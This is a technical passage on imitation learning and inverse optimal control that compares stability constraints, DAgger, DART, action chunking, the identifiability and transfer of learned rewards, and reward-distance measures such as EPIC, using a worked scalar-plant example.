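This is a linear matrix inequality, so it is convex in M and L, and the gain is K = LM⁻¹. The imitation loss is no longer convex in the new variables, so Havens and Hu use gradient descent and, after each step, move to the nearest point that satisfies the inequality. They also try an algorithm that alternates between fitting K and enforcing the constraint.

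They tested this on ten random plants with four states and two actions, using demonstrators that were only just stable. Unconstrained fitting often returned unstable controllers, while the constrained fits were stable with every amount of data. An earlier method that requires the gain to be optimal for some LQR cost also gave stable controllers, but its error remained larger because these demonstrators were not LQRs. When the demonstrator was an LQR, assuming optimality helped, especially with little data. An engineer should therefore assume optimality only when there is reason to believe the demonstrator is an LQR.

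Stability alone is a weak requirement. If an unconstrained fit to noisy recordings gives a gain of 0.19, the stability constraint moves it just above 0.2, where deviations take a very long time to die out. Havens and Hu's second constraint requires the loop to remain stable for all plant errors up to a chosen size. For example, if the growth factor could be as high as 1.25, the gain must exceed 0.25.

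The guarantee also depends on the plant model. Under the earlier wrong model, 0.95x + u, the unstable gain of 0.19 would pass the test.

*On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that stability constraints helped neural-network policies most when data were scarce. Pfrommer and colleagues object that such constraints are hard to enforce in practice, and that the 2021 paper had to use heuristics instead.

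Tesfazgi, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to IRL. They learn a control Lyapunov function, a function V of the state for which some available action always lowers V until the system reaches its target. Every such function is also the optimal total cost for some cost function, so learning V is a form of IRL. For a plant x(t+1) = f(x) + g(x)u, one policy that follows from V is

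u = −β [∇V(f(x)) g(x)]ᵀ

where β is a positive constant. With V = px² on the scalar plant this gives u = −2.4βp x. A gain of 0.7 requires βp ≈ 0.29, and the recordings do not determine p on its own.

The method searches for the V whose policy best explains the recordings, subject to V falling on average in every state except the target, including states that no recording covers. The formula also avoids solving a new optimal control problem for every candidate cost, which most IRL methods have to do. However, the method needs an accurate plant model and a demonstrator that always steers towards a single target and becomes more consistent as it gets there.

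The learned V need not be the demonstrator's optimal cost, because the formula is only a substitute for the optimal policy. Tesfazgi and colleagues also note that each V fits a range of cost functions. The method is therefore better suited to producing a stable imitator than to inferring the demonstrator's objective.

### Scoring whole runs

The imitators with gains of 0.19 and 0.41 had the same action error on the demonstrator's states, but in 100-step rollouts from x = 1, their mean squared distances from the demonstrator's path are about 3.0 and 0.01 respectively. A learner could minimise this distance directly.

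In *Direct Loss Minimization Inverse Optimal Control*, Doerr, Ratliff and colleagues (2015) search for cost parameters without using gradients. Their algorithm draws random sets of parameters, plans a motion with each, and measures how far the motion is from the demonstration. It then draws new parameters near the best ones, adjusting the size and direction of its steps based on which changes helped. Because the search needs only one score per candidate, the loss can be almost anything computable.

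They used up to 25 cost features to plan motions for a humanoid robot's arm and hand. Demonstrating full motions by moving the arm by hand made them jerky, so in one experiment they sketched only the hand's path around an obstacle, with 24 sketches for each of two styles. On sketches kept out of training, the learned costs did better than random costs and costs learned for the other style. The sketches didn't constrain the elbow, so the researchers added a penalty on its height, which lowered the elbow on the test problems too. In another experiment they demonstrated only where to grasp a 60 cm object, and the planned grasps came within a few millimetres of that point.

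These scores came from planned motions, not from closed-loop runs with disturbances. If the demonstrator had been reacting to pushes, the method could favour the wrong cost for the same reason as the trajectory loss that Cao and colleagues studied. The same search could instead score simulated closed-loop runs, but it would then have to solve many more planning problems for each candidate. Even then, a wrong cost could score well by compensating for a wrong plant model.

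*Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer* (Chen, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) guards against a different mistake, assuming too much about what the demonstrator would do elsewhere. The learner minimises a chosen loss against whichever demonstrator would make that loss largest while still matching the recorded feature averages. In the earlier three-route example, a driver who takes route A 80% of the time and route C 20% also averages 1.4 km of local road, so the learner must allow for that driver. If the real demonstrator is among those considered, the learner's expected loss against it cannot exceed the worst-case value. The learner may also have a different body from the demonstrator, but the method requires a model of how each one moves.

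Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, work out which statistics a learner must match to keep errors from compounding. They consider tasks of T steps, with an average mismatch of ε per step:

- A learner can match average rewards over its own runs, for every reward it considers possible. This requires running the learner, and its total reward then falls short by an amount proportional to εT. Generative adversarial imitation learning belongs to this group.
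- A learner can match the long-term value of actions in the demonstrator's recorded states. This needs only recordings, but the shortfall can grow as εT².
- A learner can match the long-term value of actions in its own states. This requires both runs and answers from the demonstrator, and the bound is εHT. H is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards.

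Swamy and colleagues also construct tasks in which the shortfall in the second case grows as εT², so no algorithm of the same type can avoid this growth in general. However, ε measures a different mismatch in each of the three cases. If a learner drives off a cliff in a few runs, its rewards in those runs differ from the demonstrator's at every later step, and the first kind of mismatch includes all of those differences. A small ε is therefore harder to achieve in the first case, which partly explains the better bound there.

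### Querying the demonstrator in the learner's states

The DAgger algorithm (short for dataset aggregation) of Ross and colleagues collects the corrections that ordinary recordings lack:

1. Record the demonstrator and fit a first policy to its actions.
2. Run this policy and save the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all earlier data and fit a new policy.
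5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the demonstrator can take some of the actions so that a poor first policy does not fill the data with irrelevant states.

For example, this corrects the imitator with a gain of 0.19. Its gain was too low because the sensor noise, with a standard deviation of 0.175, was large compared with the recorded states, whose mean square was only 0.053. This imitator is unstable, so when it runs for 100 steps the mean square of its state is 3.1, and the same noise is small by comparison. If both controllers act on the true state and only the recordings are noisy, fitting the old and new data together gives a gain of about 0.294.

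Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J_E + uTε_N + a constant

Here u plays the same role as H above, and ε_N is the average error of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds. If recovery is impossible, as on the cliff road, u is about as large as T and the bound is no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

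The proof assumes that the policy can fit the demonstrator well in all the collected states and that the loss is strongly convex, which rules out most neural networks. DAgger also has to run imperfect policies, which could damage a real machine. In Pfrommer and colleagues' tests, its poor early runs made it worse than plain cloning on an easy swimming task.

Human demonstrators find the queries difficult because they have to say what they would do while someone else is in control. A software controller doesn't have this problem. Ahn, Mhammedi and colleagues (2022), in *Model Predictive Control via On-Policy Imitation Learning*, point out that an engineer can query an MPC in any state by solving its planning problem there. If one solution takes 10 milliseconds, 50,000 take about eight minutes. A PI controller's output also depends on its accumulated error, though, so the query must include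 that value. An MPC may have no solution in a state from which it cannot respect its limits, so Ahn and colleagues query it at the nearest allowed state.

Their own algorithm, which is related to DAgger but older, learns a separate controller for each time step. To train the controller for step 10, it runs the controllers for steps 0 to 9 and queries the MPC in the states they reach, so each controller trains on the same distribution of states that it will meet in use. Training a controller for every step would be impractical for long tasks, but on a linear plant an MPC eventually brings the state into a region where no limit matters and it acts as an LQR. The learner switches to that LQR after a number of steps estimated from the data. The learner also imitates a robust MPC, which stays further from the limits and so leaves room for small errors.

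Ahn and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the learned controller stabilises the plant and keeps it within its limits, and that the controller's cost approaches the MPC's. In simulation, the controller did better than behaviour cloning. The guarantees cover only linear plants, and calculating the LQR requires a plant model.

### Committing to short action sequences

Robot policies often use action chunking, which means they predict a sequence of actions and carry out several of them before observing the state again. This can help a learner that has a wrong feedback rule, because it applies the rule less often.

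Plant A in the proof by Simchowitz and colleagues is stable if left alone. A learner that mistakes it for plant B responds to a small error in y with u = 0.9y, although the correct response is −1.4y. If the learner measures the state at every step, it repeats the mistake and y grows by a factor of 2.3 each time. If it instead carries out a chunk of 20 actions without measuring the state again, it makes the mistake only once, because its model predicts that y is now zero and needs no further correction. The error first rises to about 3.1 times its original size, then falls to 38% of that size by the end of the chunk because the plant is stable. With chunks of 30 actions it falls to 6%, but with chunks of ten it is still 85% larger than at the start, so chunks that short do not stabilise this loop.

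In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that long enough action chunks make the real loop stable if the plant is stable without control, the policies are smooth and the learned policy stabilises the learner's model of the plant. The model need not be close to the real plant. Under these conditions, the total squared trajectory error is at most a constant times the total squared action error on the demonstrator's recordings, however long the task. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the plant and policy, and chunks longer than this bring little further benefit.

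This theorem applies only if the learner executes each chunk of actions before replanning, so it does not cover an MPC, which replans after every action. In a simulated tool-hanging task, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved success, even though the policy could observe the full state.

Chunking increases the error on the original scalar plant. A push of 0.01 after the first action of a ten-step chunk grows to about 0.05 before the controller measures the state again. Zhang and colleagues note that many robot arms avoid this problem because a fast inner controller holds the arm at each commanded position, which makes the system the policy controls stable. For plants that are unstable without control, the lower bound by Simchowitz and colleagues rules out any general remedy that uses only ordinary recordings, so the engineer has to collect different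 data.

### What each method needs

In the table, "runs" means closed-loop runs of the learner during training, either on the real plant or in an accurate simulator.

| Method | Plant model | Demonstrator queries | Runs | Other requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-loss | Yes | No | Helpful | The demonstrator's cost function |
| Derivative matching | No | Yes, unless its derivatives are available | No | A smooth demonstrator |
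| Stability constraint on the gain | Yes | No | No | A linear plant and policy |
| Lyapunov-based IRL | Yes | No | No | A single target state |
| Direct loss minimisation | Yes, for planning | No | Optional | Many planning problems |
| Matching average rewards | No | No | Yes | Rewards that include the true one |
| DAgger | No | Yes | Yes | A demonstrator that can recover |
| Step-by-step imitation of MPC | Yes, for the LQR | Yes | Yes | A linear plant |
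| Action chunking | No | No | No | A plant that is stable without control |

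## Choosing demonstrations and testing the learned cost

A good controller removes deviations quickly, so recordings of it contain little information about its cost function, and no fitting method can recover what they lack. Engineers can collect better recordings by disturbing the controller, starting it in unusual states or observing it on a different plant. Before trusting a learned cost, they can build a new controller from it and run that controller under conditions the recordings did not cover.

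### Why steady operation reveals little

Suppose the demonstrator applies u = −0.7x on the original scalar plant, and the recorded actions contain independent errors with standard deviation s. The least-squares estimate of the gain then has a standard error of

s / √(Σ x(t)²)

A rollout from x = 1 has a sum of squared states of 1.333, and the first three steps contribute 98% of it. With s = 0.05, the standard error of the estimated gain is 0.043. Gains within that distance of 0.7 correspond to values of q from about 0.42 to 0.73. Recording the controller for another hour after it has settled would barely narrow this range. A rollout from x = 0.01 has a sum 10,000 times smaller, so an engineer would need 10,000 of them to reach the same standard error.

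Many short runs from varied starts are more informative than one long run. On simulated LQR problems, Wang and colleagues recovered the cost coefficients accurately from 128 runs of four steps each, all with random starts. On the scalar plant, 128 such runs with starts of standard deviation 1 would give a sum of about 170, while a single run of 512 steps from x = 1 still gives 1.333.

With several state variables, the starting states also have to differ in direction. In *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026) study an MPC with a quadratic cost and no constraints. They prove that, with exact recordings, a new state adds no information if it lies on the line or plane (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) through the states already recorded, because every cost that fits the recordings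 predicts the right action there. Elsewhere, the prediction error grows at most in proportion to the distance from that line or plane.

### Disturbing the demonstrator

If engineers cannot choose the starting state, they can add noise to the demonstrator's actions while it works, which forces it to show how it recovers. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, choose the noise to resemble the learner's own mistakes:

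1. Record some demonstrations and fit a policy to them.
2. Measure how the policy's actions differ from the demonstrator's. If the errors are mostly in steering, the noise should be too.
3. Scale the noise to the error expected from the final policy, and add it to the demonstrator's actions during the next recordings.
4. Fit a new policy to all the data, using the actions the demonstrator chose before the noise was added, and repeat from step 2.

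Unlike DAgger, DART never puts an unfinished policy in control. On a simulated humanoid, it matched DAgger's final performance with a third of the computing time. DART's noise lowered the demonstrator's reward by only 5% during recording, whereas DAgger ran policies that earned 80% less than the demonstrator. Untuned noise of equal size in every direction worked badly.

Four people taught a real robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle by pushing objects aside. With 40 demonstrations per method, the robot succeeded in 79% of attempts with DART and 49% with plain behaviour cloning. Doubling DART's noise lowered its success rate to 72%, perhaps because the task became too hard for the demonstrators.

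The theory behind DART is weaker evidence than these tests. Laskey and colleagues prove that noise lowers an upper bound on the mismatch between the learner's and the demonstrator's runs. But without noise this bound is infinite whenever the learner makes any error, so the proof does not show how much noise helps. They also note that noise does not help if the learner can represent the demonstrator perfectly and has enough data.

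On the scalar plant, action noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a sum of squared states of about 1.33 over 100 steps, the same as one rollout from x = 1. The noise adds about 2.4 to the demonstrator's cost, while the rollout costs 1.4, so starting far from zero provides the data to learn the gain at a lower cost. Noise also helps to identify the plant. The models 1.2x + u and 0.92x + 0.6u predict the same next state whenever u = −0.7x, but adding 0.1 to the action moves the next state by 0.1 in the first model and 0.06 in the second.

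### Recording starts and limits

Some behaviour appears only in particular situations, so engineers have to record those situations deliberately. A robot's demonstrations should show it moving promptly from rest, since some policies never get the robot moving. If the new controller will have to respect limits, some recordings should reach those limits.

In Zanon and Bemporad's example with three actions, three matching costs produced the same actions until the state reached its limit. If the cost weights each action's departure separately, each action's reduction at the limit is inversely proportional to its weight. Recorded reductions of 1.09, 0.01 and 1.09 therefore imply weights in the ratio 1 : 100 : 1, which could not be found from recordings away from the limit. This works only if the demonstrator optimises at the limit rather than clipping its actions.

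### Observing the demonstrator in several environments

A second environment can separate costs that agree in the first. Take the cost Qx² + 2Sxu + u² on the scalar plant. A gain of 0.7 tells us only that

Q = 0.56 − 0.1S

Suppose the same demonstrator then controls a plant that grows by 80% a step and uses a gain of 1.349. The LQR equations for that plant give

Q = 0.56 + 0.93S

The two equations agree only at S = 0 and Q = 0.56, so the cost is now unique.

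The environments need to differ enough. If the second plant grows by 25% a step, overestimating its gain by 0.01 gives S = −0.54. With 80% growth, the same error gives S = −0.07. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are by the angles between their sets of reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged, rather than only checking whether the equations have a unique solution.

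*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives that yes-or-no test for problems with n states and demonstrators that follow the maximum-entropy model. Two demonstrators with the same reward determine it up to a constant if and only if a matrix built from their transition probabilities and discount factors has rank 2n − 1. The test assumes the demonstrators' policies are known exactly.

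They also prove that no number of demonstrators can determine the reward if the state includes a variable that evolves on its own, such as the weather. A reward for sunshine, for example, would not change any decision. This ambiguity is harmless until the controller can affect the variable, as it could affect the sunlight in a room if someone let it close the blinds.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner design the environments. In their maze example, an agent always walks to square x, but square y might also be rewarding. The learner moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and the agent now goes to y. With a discount factor of 0.8, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the reward at x.

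If the experimenter can choose any dynamics and the reward depends only on the state, the number of environments needed to learn it grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the required precision. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Each round halves the uncertainty about every state at once, so 100 states and a precision of 0.01 need about 21 environments. Engineers can rarely build such environments, so Amin and Singh give a method for choosing from a fixed list.

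In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the most recent work on this problem, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first cycle through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then request demonstrations where they expect to learn most about the parts that remain uncertain. They prove that the error in the available environments then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. In other environments, some error may remain however much data they collect, because behaviour there may depend on parts of the reward that no available environment reveals.

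The table gives results from simulated problems with 20 states and 100 demonstrations per method. Each number is the worst shortfall in performance across 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. The training environments differed from one another either to a similar degree or unevenly.

| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
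| Cycling, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice helped mainly when the environments differed unevenly. IRL transferred worse than behaviour cloning when trained on only one environment, and learning a reward became an advantage only when the demonstrations covered several. The initial cycling, which the proof requires, made the results slightly worse.

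In a test with 100 mazes, active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. It often chose mazes with unreachable goals, where the demonstrator wandered at random and so showed that all the ordinary squares it could reach were equally rewarding.

### Learning a reward that transfers from one environment

Engineers who have only one environment need stronger assumptions about the reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* builds potential shaping into the classifier, whose learned part is

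f(x, x⁺) = g(x) + γh(x⁺) − h(x)

where x⁺ is the next state. The function h can absorb the shaping, and only g is carried to the new environment. If the plant is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the paper proves that perfect training makes g equal to the true reward up to a constant.

The plant must also allow enough different transitions between its states. For example, if a machine alternates between loading and unloading at every step, no action changes how often it loads, so we cannot tell from the recordings whether loading is rewarding in itself. If a new version of the machine can keep loading, the learned reward may favour the wrong choice between loading and unloading.

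The original tests showed good transfer, but in the 2026 tests by Diwan and colleagues, new policies trained on these rewards did poorly even when the robot had not changed.

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that maximum-entropy methods learn high rewards along the demonstrated paths and nearly uniform low rewards elsewhere, so a new policy that starts far from these paths gets little guidance. The method instead adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it for one more step matches the demonstrator's actions better. Because the policy explores during training, the reward has to guide it from many states.

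In one test, a simulated robot arm learned to reach goals within a 20 cm cube. When the goals came from a 55 cm cube, new policies trained on the BC-IRL reward succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 34% for adversarial IRL and 35% for behaviour cloning. The test changed the goals but not the arm's dynamics.

In a simpler navigation task, part of BC-IRL's advantage was faster training. After 5 million training steps from new starting points, policies ended 0.04 from the goal with BC-IRL and 0.53 with adversarial IRL. With three times as much training, the adversarial IRL policy came within 0.08. The adversarial IRL reward peaked near the goal, but the policy took much longer to reach that peak.

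Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) say in *ConTraIRL* that transfer remains unreliable for new combinations of dynamics and goals. They learn separate representations of the two so that a learner can recombine them, and report better transfer than earlier methods with limited guidance from the new setting.

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) reduce the effect of errors in the reward estimate. The usual approach estimates the reward in the old environment and then plans with it in the new one, so estimation errors carry over in proportion to their size. Estimating the reward and planning together removes this proportional effect and leaves smaller, higher-order ones. A test on a simulator of sepsis treatment supported the theory. The method cannot recover parts of the reward that cannot be identified from the old environment.

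### Running the learned cost under new conditions

The most direct test of the learned cost is to minimise it again under each new condition and compare the resulting controller with the demonstrator. The conditions should include new starting states, disturbances, changed limits and changed dynamics. In simulation, engineers can give both controllers the same disturbances, so that any difference in behaviour comes from the controllers.

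Useful comparisons include settling time, how often and how far each controller exceeds a limit, and the stability margin. For the scalar plant, the table gives the number of steps each controller takes to bring a deviation of 1 below 0.01, and how much strength the actuator can lose before the loop becomes unstable. In the changed plant, a deviation grows by 80% a step without control.

| Cost | Steps, original plant | Tolerated loss, original plant | Steps, changed plant | Tolerated loss, changed plant |
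|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's, 0.56x² + u² | 7 | 71% | 6 | 41% |
| Biased fit, 0.40x² + u² | 8 | 69% | 7 | 40% |
| Shaped, x² + 2.4xu + 2u² | 7 | 71% | 12 | 29% |

On the original plant, the shaped cost passes perfectly and the biased fit looks slightly worse. On the changed plant, the biased fit is still nearly right, but the shaped cost takes twice as long as the demonstrator's cost and leaves a smaller margin. An engineer who tested only the original plant would choose the wrong cost for the changed one.

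This comparison needs a demonstrator that adapts to the new plant, such as a human operator or an MPC with an updated model. A controller with a fixed gain of 0.7 would itself be unstable on the new plant, so the engineer would have to compare the results with written requirements instead.

Changing the planning horizon is another useful test. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil recorded eight steps of an MPC that planned ten steps ahead, then predicted its actions at 1,000 new states when it planned only two steps ahead. The average error was 0.38 for the learned cost and 1.86 for a policy fitted directly to the recordings. The learned cost captured much of the effect of the shorter horizon, although it was not exactly right because it had three unknown weights and the recorded policy had only two gains.

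### Measuring the distance between rewards

If the true reward is known, as in a simulation, researchers can also compare it directly with the learned one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a measure called EPIC, which first removes any potential shaping from both rewards by subtracting suitable averages. It then computes

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two results over a chosen distribution of states, actions and next states. The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, a constant or a positive scale, and 1 for opposite rewards. *STARC* (2023) gives an equivalent form of EPIC, which removes the shaping, rescales both rewards to the same size and then measures how far apart they are.

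A distance of 0 means that the same behaviour is optimal under both rewards on every plant, if the chosen distribution covers all transitions and the discount factor is unchanged. Other values are harder to interpret. For the scalar plant, let x, u and the next state be independent with a standard normal distribution, and set γ = 1. The distance from the demonstrator's cost is then 0.06 for the biased fit in the last table and 0.32 for the shaped cost. The cost 2.4(u + 0.7x)² is only slightly further away than the shaped cost, at 0.36, but minimising it on the changed plant gives the old gain, and the deviation grows.

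The result also depends on the chosen distribution. If the standard deviation of the states is 0.1 instead of 1, the distance to the shaped cost falls from 0.32 to 0.04. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises the opposite concern, that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions outside their training data, where their values may be inaccurate. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), computing EPIC exactly also requires the reward for every transition, which is feasible only in small problems.

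A real demonstrator's true cost is unknown, so engineers can only compare learned costs with each other. A large distance between two learned costs that fit the demonstrations equally well is a warning that at least one may be wrong, but both can be wrong even when the distance is small.

### Finding the cause of a failure

If a learned cost fails these tests, the following checks help find out why. The checks for wrong assumptions come first because the later ones rely on the assumed form of the cost and the plant model.

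1. Wrong assumptions: fit the cost separately to different groups of states. Weights that change by more than the noise can explain, as they would for the operator who always applies a correction of 0.3, point to a wrong form of cost or a missing input. Action errors that follow the time of day, an earlier action or the accumulated deviation also suggest a missing input. Next-state errors that follow the state or action point to a wrong plant model.

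2. Biased fit: simulate a demonstrator that minimises the learned cost, add realistic disturbances and sensor errors, and fit the cost again. If the average result differs from the cost used in the simulation, the method is biased. In the earlier example, a sensor error lowered the estimate of q from 0.56 to 0.448. Simulating a demonstrator with q = 0.448 and the same sensor error gives a new estimate of about 0.37. That is a fall of 18%, close to the real error of 20%, and the engineer can find it without knowing the true value.

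3. Ambiguous cost: repeat the fit from different starting guesses. If clearly different costs reach the same low loss, the data do not determine the cost. The engineer should then build a controller from each one for the intended conditions. If the controllers agree, the ambiguity is harmless there. If they disagree, the engineer needs recordings from a situation in which they act differently.

4. Error growth: run the learner and the demonstrator from the same state with the same disturbances. A small action error on the demonstrator's states, a much larger one on the learner's own states and a widening gap between the two runs point to error growth, as they do for the imitator with a gain of 0.19. If the learner's controller is stable in its own plant model but not on the real plant, the model is at fault, and the engineer should correct it before changing the cost.
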